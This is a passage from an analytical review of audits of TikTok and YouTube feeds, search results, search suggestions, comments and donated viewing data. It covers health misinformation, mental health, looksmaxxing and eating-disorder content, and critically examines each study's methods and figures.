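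The main result is in the first column of percentages. Accounts that watched mental health videos for longer were shown many more of them, and the wording of the searches made almost no difference to how many appeared. The share of these videos in the engaged accounts' feeds rose for several days and then levelled off.

This result holds after correcting for labeling errors. A person checked a random sample of 100 videos and found that the model had flagged every mental health video, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health. That percentage fits 12 correct flags out of 19, which would mean the model wrongly flagged 7 of the 88 videos on other topics, or about 8%. If it made mistakes at that rate in every feed, the true shares of mental health videos would be about 41% for engaged accounts, 11% for passive ones and 4% for avoidant ones. These figures are rough because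 the sample is very small, but the correction makes the gap between engaged and avoidant accounts relatively larger.

The same correction also undermines Jamie and colleagues' conclusion that a single search leaves a "lasting footprint", which they based on mental health videos continuing to appear even in avoidant feeds. The percentages in the first column include the 14 videos that each account watched from its search results, which add about four percentage points to the average. Together, the searched videos and the wrong flags could account for nearly all of the avoidant accounts' 11% to 13%. Because every account made a search, we also can't tell how many mental health videos TikTok would have shown to an account that hadn't.

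#### Did asking for help reduce the harmful videos?

Jamie and colleagues describe a paradox: accounts that searched for help and then engaged were shown more supportive videos but still got harmful ones. It is unclear how much harmful content they were shown, because the columns of the table give conflicting figures.

In the feed alone, the share of potentially harmful videos was about the same for engaged accounts that had asked for help (42.9%) as for those that had expressed distress (41.9%). The share was considerably lower for accounts that had asked for help only when videos from outside the feed were also counted (17.8%, against 27.2%).

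The two columns can't both be right if they use the same definition of harm. Searched videos made up only about 5% of each account's total, so if 42% of the feed was harmful, the figure for all videos would be about 40% even if none of the searched videos were harmful. The paper labels both columns as potentially harmful, but the feed-only figures are close to those it gives elsewhere for "sensitive content", so they may include a wider range of videos.

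This also casts doubt on the finding that the harmful *share* of mental health videos was similar whether an account engaged with the topic or avoided it. In the figures for all videos, potentially harmful videos make up 39% to 60% of the mental health videos for engaged accounts and 81% to 93% for avoidant ones. In the feed-only figures, the share is instead higher for engaged accounts, at about 93%, compared with a little over 70% for avoidant ones.

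The researchers also report that at least 98.5% of sessions included a potentially harmful video by the 40th video. This figure is high mostly because the sessions are long. If one video in ten is potentially harmful and these videos are scattered at random, 98.5% of 40-video sessions will include at least one (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). Almost any feed in which such videos aren't rare would produce a high figure.

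#### How much of it was false?

Misinformation was only one of the four subtypes that Jamie and colleagues counted as potentially harmful. They reasonably defined it as inaccurate claims about the causes or treatment of mental illness, or content that contradicts evidence-based guidelines. Their method was badly suited to finding it because the model used only a single screenshot, the caption, the hashtags and the on-screen text, and did not analyze speech. If a man told viewers to replace their antidepressants with magnesium in a video captioned "my story", the model would have had no way to detect that advice.

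The labels for harm were weak even before the researchers divided them into subtypes. They scored about 65% on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful videos the model caught with the share of its flags that were correct (100% is perfect). The paper charts each subtype's share of the potentially harmful videos, but the researchers didn't score the subtype labels separately because the sample of 100 was too small. The audit therefore supports the claim that the feed shows more videos on a subject to people who linger on it, but it can't reliably show whether false claims increased by the same proportion, less or more.

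Another audit, *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), collected TikTok feeds for several interests. The feed showed more and more similar videos to accounts interested in food and beauty care. For war and mental health, the researchers found no evidence of "rabbit holes" of extreme content. This is compatible with the 45% in the later audit, because a feed can fill up with ordinary videos about anxiety without becoming more extreme. Such a feed could still contain a lot of misinformation, since a calm video can recommend a useless treatment.

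### Opioid myths on YouTube

Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) measured falsehood more directly than the other studies did. In *MYTHTRIAGE*, they followed YouTube's recommendations from videos about opioids and addiction treatment, without using test accounts or a For You feed. They worked with clinical experts to choose eight common myths, such as the belief that treating addiction with medication only replaces one drug with another, or that the herbal drug kratom is a safe substitute for opioids.

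The team began with 1,776 videos found through searches. About a fifth of the search results supported a myth. In December 2024 the team collected the top four recommendations for each video, then the top four for each of those, and so on for five steps. This gave about 343,000 recommendations leading to 164,000 different videos. Software labelled the videos from their titles, descriptions, tags and transcripts, and sent difficult cases to a larger language model.

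Videos supporting an opioid myth fell from 4.9% of recommendations at the first step to 0.3% at the fifth, while videos opposing one fell from 16.4% to 1.3%. On average, following YouTube's recommendations led away from both opioid myths and accurate videos about opioids, mostly to videos on other subjects. Among videos that took a side, the proportion supporting a myth was 23% at the first step and about 19% at the fifth, a small change that could be due to rounding and labelling errors.

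For someone already watching a myth video, the share of recommendations that led to another myth video rose from 12.7% at the first step to 22.2% by the fifth. With four recommendations per video, that is from about one myth video in every two sets of recommendations to almost one per set. The overall share of myth videos can fall while this share rises, because the few left at the fifth step are probably in tight clusters, such as a kratom seller's channel that leads to other kratom sellers.

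A viewer who clicks at random soon leaves the subject, since nearly four in five recommendations lead away from myths even at the fifth step. But a viewer who always picks the video that supports the myth could often keep finding more for some time. The study counted recommendations, not clicks, so it can't show how common either kind of viewer is.

Of the recommendations attached to videos that opposed a myth, 5.4% led to videos supporting one at the first step and 3.3% at the fifth. TikTok similarly showed the pro-vaccine accounts some vaccine misinformation.

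These figures are more direct evidence than the TikTok audits of whether recommendations lead people towards falsehood, and on the average path they didn't. But the team deliberately collected the recommendations without user data, so a viewer who had watched kratom videos for a month might have got a very different list. The recommendations also appeared alongside ordinary YouTube videos, where viewers choose what to watch next, and not in YouTube Shorts, which plays videos in an automatic sequence. The 0.3% figure is also uncertain, because software that wrongly flagged three videos in a thousand would produce it even if none contained a myth.

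### Appearance and self-harm

*The Looks Trap*, a December 2026 report, has the most dramatic numbers of any recent audit, but they don't measure how much of the content was false. The report is about looksmaxxing, which Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) describes as a total physical self-improvement project aimed at young men. Looksmaxxing can involve severe diets, injections of copper peptides and unregulated drugs.

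*TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts Within Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group. The researchers registered six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. During two hours of scrolling, the accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. The researchers analysed 6,781 recommended posts, or about one every six seconds if every account scrolled for the full two hours.

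*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page from the Center for Countering Digital Harm, gives the main results for test accounts on TikTok. TikTok showed one account harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another suicide or self-harm content within five. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules. After the researchers simulated worsening anxiety about the body, the accounts received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations.

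The accounts in the audit started with an interest in fitness, and their feeds quickly moved to self-harm videos. The researchers made the accounts act increasingly anxious, so the feed was at least partly following their behavior. The audit therefore doesn't show that an interest in fitness alone leads to self-harm videos. The result is still serious if the accounts are supposed to belong to 13-year-olds, because an app could respond to a child's growing anxiety by showing less of this material.

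The times of five and eight minutes are for individual accounts and don't show what was typical. "19 times as many" could mean a rise from 1 video to 19 or from 20 to 380, and 380 would be a much larger share of the set of 6,781. "One in four" applies only to the second hour, when the feed had had time to respond.

The group did not count false health claims. Looksmaxxing videos probably contain many, for instance about the safety of injecting peptides, but a video can break TikTok's rules on dangerous body modification and still describe the procedure accurately. *Deadly by Design* (2022), which the organisation published under its earlier name, Center for Countering Digital Hate, warned of mental health risks from TikTok's algorithm but did not count false health claims either. Both reports are relevant to whether feeds protect young people from harmful content.

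Jamie and colleagues cite one audit in which accounts registered as under 18 received harmful content at almost the same rate as adult accounts, and another in which minors' accounts sometimes received more. TikTok's age settings may therefore protect minors less than parents would expect.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how broadly the researchers defined their topics. Jamie and colleagues counted any video about emotional distress, coping or psychological well-being, and told the model to include doubtful cases, so a video about a bad breakup could easily qualify. Pecher and colleagues' accounts responded only to vaccine videos that took one side. TikTok has far more videos about feeling sad than recent videos against vaccines, so even a recommender system that treated both topics the same way could fill nearly half a feed with the first but probably not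 with the second. Gaming and food, which filled more than half of the feeds in Baumann and colleagues' audit, are also very broad topics.

A fairer comparison would be between anti-vaccine videos and an equally narrow category of mental health videos, such as those telling people to stop taking antidepressants. Nobody has published that comparison for these feeds.

How the accounts treated other subjects also matters. The engaged mental health accounts skipped every other subject, so the system had only one kind of video that held their attention. The vaccine accounts also watched cooking videos, which gave the system something else to recommend later on, though this doesn't explain why vaccine videos were scarce at the start. Real people are more like the vaccine accounts in this respect, since hardly anyone who worries about vaccines is interested in nothing else. An audit using accounts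 with a single interest may therefore overstate how far a topic can take over an ordinary person's feed.

Moderation probably explains some of the difference too. TikTok has rules against harmful medical misinformation and has applied them to vaccine videos for years. It has much less reason to remove videos in which people describe being depressed, and it shouldn't. Looksmaxxing is newer, and moderators have to decide when advice on getting a sharper jaw becomes dangerous. If moderation is the main reason anti-vaccine videos were so rare, the result may not extend to subjects that TikTok has moderated less, such as hormone testing, parasite cleanses or sunscreen.

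Each mental health account saw 280 videos in its feed over a week, while each vaccine account saw about 1,250 in 15 days. The vaccine accounts had about twice as many days and more than four times as many videos in which to get a response, so too short a test is a less likely explanation for the difference. The timing of the studies could also matter. TikTok's management in the United States changed between the publication of the Center for Countering Digital Harm's report and the vaccine and mental health teams' data collection, and Mosnar and colleagues have shown that older TikTok results can replicate poorly.

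The engaged mental health accounts were close to a proper test of whether the feed steers users toward one kind of video, because they spent the same length of time on every mental health video, supportive or harmful. Over the week, supportive videos increased most for the accounts that had searched for help, and potentially harmful videos increased most for those that had expressed distress.

If those trends are real, two searches on the first day affected which kind of mental health video the feed showed more often for days afterwards, even though the account gave no further sign of preference. That would be a form of steering, though it began with the user's own search terms. The evidence is only a promising hint, because the labels are so unreliable and the two sets of harm figures disagree. A fairly cheap way to find out would be to repeat the week with a model that can process the videos'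 audio, and have doctors check a few hundred of its decisions about what is false.

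## Search results, search suggestions and comments as ways in

The vaccine and mental health accounts all began with a search, as do many people with a health worry. For example, a woman who finds a lump in her breast may type a question into TikTok, get false answers and watch some of them. The system can then use both her query and her viewing to choose videos for her feed.

Search can also turn up videos that are barred from the For You feed. TikTok says these may not appear as top results, which leaves room for them lower down. In June 2025, TikTok said people made billions of searches a day on the app, up more than 40% in a year, according to Search Engine Journal.

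### From the search bar to the feed

TikTok and YouTube both use searches to shape recommendations, but neither company says how much a search counts.

Yan and Wu (2026) set out to personalise the feeds of TikTok test accounts for a study of political comments, *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*. In a pilot, their accounts passively watched many left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, but this didn't meaningfully personalise the feeds. The researchers then had each account search for five channels by name, such as Fox News, and watch ten videos from each, every day for three days. This personalised the feeds of 17 of the 20 accounts, though a few of these needed an extra day or two. In the successful left-leaning accounts, 45% of recommended videos leaned left and 5% leaned right.

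Yan and Wu attribute the result to the searches, which they consider a clearer sign of intent than watching. But the accounts also kept returning to the same five channels, whereas the pilot accounts had watched a random mix, so the repetition may have contributed.

Searching doesn't always have this effect. It made little difference to Pecher and colleagues' anti-vaccine accounts, and the "lasting footprint" that Jamie and colleagues reported may be mostly the result of labelling errors.

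### What TikTok returned for breast cancer searches

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, by a team that includes the researchers behind the mental health audit, tested TikTok's search results in May 2026. The team created 30 accounts with the profile of a 45-year-old American woman. They used a language model to write 84 queries, giving it post titles from a breast cancer forum on Reddit as examples of how patients write. Half the queries were about symptoms before a diagnosis and half about treatment.

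The queries used three kinds of wording. Some used clinical terms, such as "core needle biopsy breast". Others used alternative-medicine terms, such as "breast swelling herbal remedies". The rest were for other patients' stories, such as "women sharing chemo stories". Each query was entered from five accounts, and software collected up to 25 results each time.

The searches produced 9,020 results, of which 7,199 were about cancer. A second language model was used to identify false, misleading or unsupported claims about cancer that could cause harm. Under its instructions, a patient's story counted only if it promoted such a claim or encouraged people to reject or avoid standard care. The table shows the share of cancer-related results that the model labelled as misinformation.

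| Wording of the search | Noticing symptoms | In treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative medicine | 54.1% | 53.5% |
| Clinical | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Other patients' stories | 3.8% | 3.2% |

The searches for patients' stories used everyday language and had the lowest rates, so informal wording doesn't explain the high rates for alternative medicine. The stage of illness made almost no difference to the rates, which the researchers call a safety gap because a false claim can do more damage to someone deciding whether to have chemotherapy.

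Results varied much more between queries than between accounts typing the same query. For alternative-medicine searches about symptoms, the share of all results labelled as misinformation ranged from 0% to 88%. The worst query was "natural ways to reduce breast lump", where the model flagged 87 of 94 cancer-related results. Each percentage in the table therefore depends heavily on which 14 queries the language model wrote, and the 9,020 results provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would.

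The low rates for clinical searches are also uncertain. A person checked 50 results and found no misinformation in 31 of them, but the model had flagged 3 of those 31, or nearly 10%. That error rate is higher than the 6% to 7% of clinical search results the model flagged, so most of those flags could be mistakes. Errors of that size can't explain the gap between 54% and 6%, but they make the researchers' headline ratio, 8.6 times as much misinformation, unreliable, because a small change in the 6% would change the ratio a lot. The model also used only one screenshot from the middle of each video, so it would have missed many spoken claims.

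Including "evidence based" in a search didn't guarantee good results. The model flagged 15 of the 55 cancer-related results for "evidence based breast cancer recovery", by far the highest share the researchers report for a clinical query.

#### Where the false videos appeared

People are more likely to watch the first result than the twentieth, so the researchers also calculated a position-weighted rate. They gave the first result a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then divided the total weight of the false results by the total weight of all results.

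If a search returns five videos and one is false, the unweighted rate of false videos is 20% wherever that video appears. If each video is instead weighted by 1 divided by its position, the five weights add up to 2.28. The weighted rate is then 44% if the false video comes first (1 ÷ 2.28) and 9% if it comes last (0.2 ÷ 2.28).

For alternative-medicine searches about symptoms, the weighted rate was 59.2%, compared with an unweighted rate of 54.1%. The model flagged 63.8% of cancer-related results in the first five positions and 48.9% in positions 11 to 25. Removing misinformation from only the top few results would therefore leave plenty for anyone who kept scrolling.

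### Steering people or returning what they asked for

If most TikTok videos about herbal remedies for breast cancer are false, a search for "breast cancer herbal remedies" will return mostly false videos even if the system only matches words. To show that the ranking favours false videos, researchers would need to know what share of all matching videos is false, and the audit does not include that figure.

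The researchers partly anticipated this objection by including some alternative-medicine queries that expressed distrust of doctors or treatment without naming a remedy, such as "doctors overreact to breast lumps" and "refused chemo breast cancer". If these also returned a lot of misinformation, the names of remedies couldn't be the whole explanation.

The paper gives no separate rate for the distrustful queries, but at least some of them returned a lot of misinformation. Every alternative-medicine query about treatment, including "refused chemo breast cancer" and "breast cancer without radiation", returned misinformation in at least 24.8% of its results. The lowest rate for symptom queries was 0%, so the published ranges don't show whether the distrustful queries about symptoms also returned a lot.

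Most of these queries probably just returned what was asked for, which still isn't strong evidence of steering. People who make videos about refusing chemotherapy often recommend whatever they did instead, so a search for refusals will find false cures.

TikTok may still have had better videos to offer. Some of the queries are reasonable medical questions. Certain older women with small, low-risk tumours can safely skip radiation after surgery, and many women past menopause take a different hormone drug instead of tamoxifen. A doctor's explanation of either would be a good answer to "breast cancer without radiation" or "tamoxifen alternatives breast cancer".

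Sceptical search queries can also return videos that rebut misinformation. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) reports that YouTube's results for searches about election misinformation contained more videos opposing it than supporting it, especially for queries about fraud in presidential elections.

A bigger gap in the breast cancer audit is that every query already implied a view of medicine. The researchers never searched for just "breast lump", as a frightened person with no particular view might. They acknowledge that this person is arguably the most important case for policy, because she is the most likely to be influenced by whatever appears.

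#### An older test with some neutral searches

For *Beware the ‘New Google’* (2022), Brewster, Arvanitis and colleagues at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, made 27 searches on TikTok in September 2022. They used a new account for each search and checked the first 20 results. They judged 105 of the 540 videos (19.4%) to contain false or misleading claims.

Eleven of the searches concerned COVID-19 or abortion, and 48 of their 220 results (22%) were false or misleading. Some of these queries were loaded, but "mRNA vaccine" and "hydroxychloroquine" were not, and each returned five false or misleading videos. The second result for "hydroxychloroquine" showed a woman claiming to make the drug at home from grapefruit and lemon peel. None of Google's results for "mRNA vaccine" made false or misleading claims about COVID-19.

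The test shows that in 2022 a person could type a neutral medical term into TikTok and get false answers. It can't show how often this happens in general, because the analysts ran each search once and chose subjects that were already attracting misinformation. People could also easily get around a blocked phrase by rewording it. TikTok returned nothing for "mugwort abortion", but 13 of the first 20 results for "does mugwort induce abortion" promoted unproven herbal methods.

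### Suggested searches

The app can also suggest what to search for. When the NewsGuard analysts typed "covid vaccine", TikTok suggested "covid vaccine injury", "covid vaccine exposed" and "covid vaccine hiv". Google suggested searches such as "walk-in covid vaccine".

The analysts' counts don't show that following TikTok's alarming-sounding search suggestions led to more misinformation. The suggested search "COVID vaccine injury" returned six false or misleading videos and another suggestion, "COVID vaccine truths", returned three, while "mRNA vaccine" returned five. The analysts published no count for "covid vaccine" itself, which would have been the natural comparison.

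TikTok also puts suggested searches on videos, so a user can see one without opening the search bar. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (Annabell, Gorwa and colleagues, 2025) describes them appearing below a video, above the comments and as highlighted words within comments. TikTok tells creators that it uses AI to generate them, based on factors including the comments on a video and what other people search for after watching it.

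A search suggestion can introduce a topic that neither the viewer nor the video raised. Annabell and colleagues collected suggestions from 110 videos by the ten most-followed Dutch influencers. On one day, 18 of the 23 suggestions on Nilab Kar's videos were about her relationships, including "nilab kar and her ex", although the videos didn't mention a partner. Commenters had probably been speculating about one.

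Comments on health videos could lead viewers to misinformation through search suggestions. Suppose a dermatologist posts an accurate video about sunscreen, and dozens of people comment that sunscreen causes cancer. TikTok might then suggest the search "sunscreen causes cancer", and a viewer who had never heard this could tap it and reach a page of videos containing the claim. Organised groups might be able to do this deliberately. During the 2024 Super Bowl, people repeatedly posted comments naming two Palestinian journalists, and "Bisan and Motaz NFL" became a suggested search.

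Annabell and colleagues did not study health, and their sample is small. They cite news reports of creators complaining about suggestions related to weight loss and HIV, but nobody seems to have measured how often suggestions lead to false health claims. Users can't turn suggestions off, and they could report those above the comments but not those below the video. Creators can keep particular words out of suggestions by filtering their comments, although Annabell and colleagues found no mention of this in TikTok's official documentation.

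Suggested searches make it harder to tell what a user chose. If a user taps a search about sunscreen that TikTok suggested, a viewing record might list the videos that follow as search results. The search would then look like the user's own idea, even though TikTok supplied both the subject and the wording.

TikTok also encourages creators to make videos on topics people search for. It shows them popular topics that have few videos, and "search value" is one of four factors in the formula for its Creator Rewards Program. Because the program pays creators partly for meeting search demand, it could prompt a pharmacist to answer a neglected question about a drug or, just as easily, prompt someone to invent a remedy.

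### Does viewing history change search results?

If watching false videos led to more misinformation in later search results, search and the feed could reinforce each other. Most of the evidence on this comes from YouTube's ordinary search and is several years old. In *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020) tested for this effect using more than 150 accounts and five topics, including vaccines and the flat earth. For new accounts, age, gender and location within the United States did not significantly affect the amount of misinformation in search results.

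In *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*, Juneja and Mitra (2020) had accounts watch 20 videos that promoted a false claim, debunked it or took no side, and then run searches. They found that watch history affected search results only for vaccines. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos got more misinformation in their search results but more debunking videos in their recommendations. The researchers attribute the debunking recommendations to YouTube's efforts to recommend fewer anti-vaccine videos, which apparently hadn't fixed search.

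The search finding was weak. Even if history had no effect on any of the five subjects, there would be about a one-in-five chance of a result at least this strong for one or more of them.

It also failed to replicate in the Kempelen Institute's *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021). Each account watched 40 videos promoting a false claim, with ten runs per topic. The researchers scored search results from −1, where every video debunks the claim, to 1, where every video promotes it. For vaccines, the score was −0.60 before the accounts watched the videos and −0.63 afterwards, so the results still leaned towards debunking. This time the recommendations got worse, with the share promoting anti-vaccine claims rising from 2% to 13%. On this evidence, watching false videos was more likely to affect YouTube's recommendations than its search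 results.

The amount of misinformation in search results may vary more between countries than within one. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) found COVID-19 misinformation in 31.55% of the top ten YouTube results for 48 queries, with significantly more in South Africa than in the United States. The study's accounts sorted results in four ways, so the overall figure may not match what people see by default. YouTube says it prioritises authoritative sources in medical searches, but it may have fewer to choose from in some countries and languages.

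### Comments

An accurate video can still expose viewers to false claims in its comments. In the breast cancer audit, a language model labelled the comments separately from the videos. It flagged misinformation in the comments on 35.9% of the videos labelled as misinformation and 9.7% of the others.

Videos that were not false themselves accounted for 323 of the 702 videos with false comments, or 46%, because they far outnumbered the false videos. A study that counts only false videos would miss them. The researchers report no human check of the comment labels, and they don't know how many people read the comments or whether the false ones persuaded anyone. A video with more comments also has more chances to include a false one.

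The order of comments matters because few people read hundreds of them, and TikTok doesn't let users sort them by date or popularity. Yan and Wu tested whether the order depends on the viewer. In April 2025 they compared the comments shown to their 17 politically trained accounts and five new ones on 65 videos about the 2024 US election, all from politically neutral channels.

The accounts saw nearly the same comments, whatever their politics, but on some videos the order differed more between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts than among accounts on the same side. The researchers measured this with a score that is near zero when political leaning makes no difference and 1 when the two groups are as distinct as possible. The typical video scored close to zero, but more than a quarter scored above 0.25.

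Yan and Wu found that TikTok didn't consistently put comments matching an account's political leaning first, but they could examine this on only five videos, all from the public affairs channel C-SPAN. On some of these videos, right-leaning accounts tended to see right-leaning comments higher up, while the pattern for left-leaning comments was mixed.

Nobody has published a similar test on health videos. If TikTok does reorder comments on those videos, two parents could watch the same paediatrician explain a vaccine and see different comments first. One might see a nurse's answer to a question about fever, and the other a story about a supposed vaccine injury.

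## What real users are shown, and how much of it they choose

A test account has no real user's symptoms or friends behind it, and usually no viewing history. Researchers need a real user's viewing record to find out what the feed shows someone like a woman who has used TikTok for three years and worries about her thyroid. European data protection law gives her the right to get a copy of that record from TikTok, and she can share it with researchers, who call this data donation.

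Donated records are good evidence of what people see but much weaker evidence of why they see it, because someone who wants false cures will find more of them than other people do under almost any system, even one that makes no recommendations.

### What the records contain

Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) collected files from 347 users for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*. The files cover 9.2 million video views between July 2020 and February 2022. This is early work for the field, but later projects have used the same kind of file.

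The file lists a link to each video and the time it started. It also lists the user's likes, searches, shares, follows and comments, but not which video a comment was about. It doesn't record how long the user watched, so the researchers estimated this from the gap before the next video began. They assumed that a gap of more than 105 seconds meant the user had put the phone down.

According to the team, the viewing history also doesn't show how the user reached a video. A video that starts seconds after a search for "thyroid detox" was probably a search result, but one that starts five minutes later could just as well have come from the For You feed or a friend's message.

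Links don't show what is in the videos, so the team had to fetch captions, hashtags and view counts from TikTok afterwards. They managed this for 83.4% of the 4.9 million different videos. The rest had been deleted or belonged to accounts that had since gone private. These gaps could bias estimates of health misinformation, because TikTok deletes some videos for making false claims. If, for example, 2% of the videos still online contain a false health claim and 6% of the missing ones did, the true rate is about 2.7%, a third higher than the rate among the videos still online.

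TikTok's own records were also incomplete. None of the 347 files contained any likes for one two-month period, and none recorded shares before late July 2021.

### Who donates

Zannettou and colleagues advertised to American adults and paid $5 to $20 per data donation, but just over half of the people who responded lived in Africa, where the team suspects the payment was worth more. Nine in ten respondents were 34 or younger, and over half had a university degree. The team found 31 attempts to donate the same data again under another email address.

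Participants had to have been active on TikTok for at least three months. This excluded accounts created just to earn the participation fee, but also anyone who had quit the app because the feed upset them.

*The Washington Post* used submissions from readers to build a database of TikTok user data, which Online Journalism Awards' *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* describes as the largest ever. The newspaper's readers are not typical TikTok users, and those whose feeds have filled with videos about anxiety may be more likely than others to submit their data. This selection makes averages across the sample unreliable. It has less effect on comparisons within one person's record, such as what the feed showed before and after they watched a particular video.

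### What people do with the videos

The typical donor in the earlier dataset spent 27 minutes a day watching about 90 videos. Only 10.3% of views were of videos from accounts the person already followed. Over the first 120 days of use, the average number of followed accounts rose from 40 to 350, but the share of views from those accounts hardly changed. The share was also about 10% in the *Post*'s records, which came from over 1,100 volunteers, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). A user who follows fifty careful doctors should therefore still expect most videos to come from other accounts.

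Donors finished 45% of the videos they were shown and abandoned 24% before a fifth of the running time had passed. For someone who sees 90 videos a day, that is about 22 barely watched videos. An exposure rate calculated from a donated history counts a video promoting a false cancer cure the same whether the user swiped it away after two seconds or watched it three times.

The share of videos people finished stayed flat over the 120 days, even as the system had more time to learn their tastes. Meanwhile, the number of videos they watched per day roughly doubled, and they liked a growing share of what they saw, up from 6% to 12% for accounts they didn't follow. It may be hard to predict which videos people will finish, or people may become choosier. Zannettou and colleagues also suggest that TikTok may mix in videos people will skip because an unpredictable feed keeps them scrolling, but they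 can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

### How much of the feed follows the user's interests

The best-known estimate of how much TikTok personalises real feeds comes from the same donations. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) labelled the first 1,000 videos shown to each of 220 donors as "exploit" (chosen to fit the user's interests) or "explore" (something else). They concluded that 30% to 50% of recommended videos were "exploit".

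The researchers couldn't see why TikTok recommended each video, so they labelled a video "exploit" if it matched at least one of seven clues. For example, it might have the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or share a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end. They ignored generic hashtags such as #fyp.

Some videos will match by chance, so the team made scrambled feeds by swapping videos between users. In these, 20% of videos still got the "exploit" label, compared with a little over 50% in the real feeds. The lower end of the range, 30%, is the difference between the two, and the upper end is the uncorrected figure for the real feeds.

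Subtraction overcorrects slightly, because chance matches matter only among videos that weren't personalised. If the clues identify every personalised video and wrongly label 20% of the others, a total of 50% means that about 38% were personalised. Using a chance rate of 31%, the figure for five bots that watched, skipped and liked at random, lowers the estimate to about 28%. The bots' figure is probably too high, because TikTok may have personalised their feeds a little. The figure from the scrambled feeds may be too low, because they mix videos from users who joined at different times and so separate videos that share hashtags popular in a given week.

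The paper also concludes that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation, but its method partly guarantees this result. Users with the most "exploit" videos had liked 14% of their videos, while those with the fewest had liked 3%. However, a user's likes help determine which videos get that label. If two people see the same fifty videos and one likes ten while the other likes one, the first person's next video is far more likely to share a hashtag with something she liked, and so to be labelled "exploit".

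Mosnar and colleagues applied the same measure to their test accounts in 2025 and got results near the low end of the range, with accounts that followed creators scoring well below it. They suggest that TikTok may now explore more at the start. The 30% to 50% range describes how closely videos resemble a user's earlier ones, whatever the topic, so a feed could score 50% because of cooking videos alone.

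### Mental health in readers' histories

The closest thing to a large, recent donation study on health is the *Post*'s analysis of nearly 900 American users' histories, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) carried in December. It found mental health content "stickier" than many other subjects, including politics, cats and Taylor Swift. Users who watched one such video were more easily shown others, and the videos were harder to get rid of afterwards. Russell, a 35-year-old user, said scrolling past them didn't seem to help.

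This partly agrees with the results from test accounts that lingered on mental health videos and were then shown many more. The agreement is useful because donors have ordinary habits and many interests, and TikTok can hardly dismiss them as bots. The two kinds of evidence agree less about how easily users can get rid of the videos, since test accounts that skipped mental health videos from the start saw rather few. A feed may be harder to change after months of viewing than after a week.

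The comparison with cats is more informative than a raw count, but it doesn't show whether TikTok favours the subject. The breadth of the category may again explain part of the result. People may also take longer to skip videos on some subjects. If a user swipes away a cat video after one second but a burnout video after four, the system gets a weaker signal that the user doesn't want videos about burnout. The files also don't include taps on "Not interested", so an analyst can't tell a user who asked for fewer such videos from one who just scrolled on.

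The analysis covered mental health as a subject and did not examine false claims about it. *What the Tech Giants don't want you to know* (2025), a report by Analysis & Numbers for the Danish government, used donated data from three platforms to examine "potentially harmful content". No published data-donation study seems to have measured how many false health claims people's short-video feeds contain.

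### People with eating disorders

The most striking results from donated data concern people who are already ill. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 healthy people. They sorted the videos into categories by hashtag and estimated how much more likely each category was to appear in the feeds of people with eating disorders. The table gives the results as quoted in the psychology newsletter article *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, and also converts them into multiples.

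| Category | Increase for people with eating disorders | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 142% | 2.4 |
| Appearance | 146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | 335% | 4.4 |
| Pro-eating-disorder | 4,343% | 44 |

The last figure is so large partly because healthy people almost never get such videos. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a later paper by Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), reports absolute numbers for 42 people with eating disorders, apparently the same people as in the earlier paper. They received an average of 5,871 videos in a month, 39 of them pro-eating-disorder. If the two papers' categories are comparable, a healthy person with similar use would have got about one. The number varied widely among the patients, half of whom got 13 or fewer, while one got 157.

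Seeing 39 videos a month that glamorise starvation is serious for someone with anorexia, even though they make up less than 1% of the total. But a reader might wrongly infer from the "4,343%" figure that the feed consists of little else.

#### Did the patients ask for these videos?

Griffiths and colleagues found that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to like dieting videos, but much more likely to be shown them. In the 2026 review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain take this to suggest a feedback loop based on passive signals such as watch time. The newsletter makes the stronger claim that the algorithms "specifically target" vulnerable young women.

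The finding rules out the simplest explanation, that patients get more dieting videos because they tap "like" on more of them, but other behaviour of theirs could still be the cause. A person preoccupied with her weight may well watch a dieting video twice without tapping anything. She may also have searched for diets, or followed someone who posts about them. A system that gave everyone more of what they watched for longest would produce the same gap between the groups without detecting eating disorders at all.

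Such a system would still harm her. Watch time is a particularly bad guide to what someone wants when part of her illness is being unable to look away. The patients in the study found it considerably harder to stop using TikTok than the healthy group, although both groups used it for about the same amount of time.

The 2024 results also linked more heavily skewed feeds to more severe symptoms. The 2026 paper found no such link among its 42 patients for either pro-eating-disorder or recovery videos. With so few patients, it could reliably detect only fairly strong links, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Neither study could show whether the videos made anyone worse or whether sicker people watched more of them.

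#### When people look for recovery

*Blurring the Boundaries* suggests that recovery videos, which a person trying to get better might reasonably seek out, often come with harmful ones. Patients whose feeds contained more recovery videos also got more pro-eating-disorder videos, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order. The correlation was still 0.81 after allowing for how much each person used TikTok. The main analysis excluded about a quarter of the videos the researchers identified, because they carried both recovery and pro-eating-disorder hashtags.

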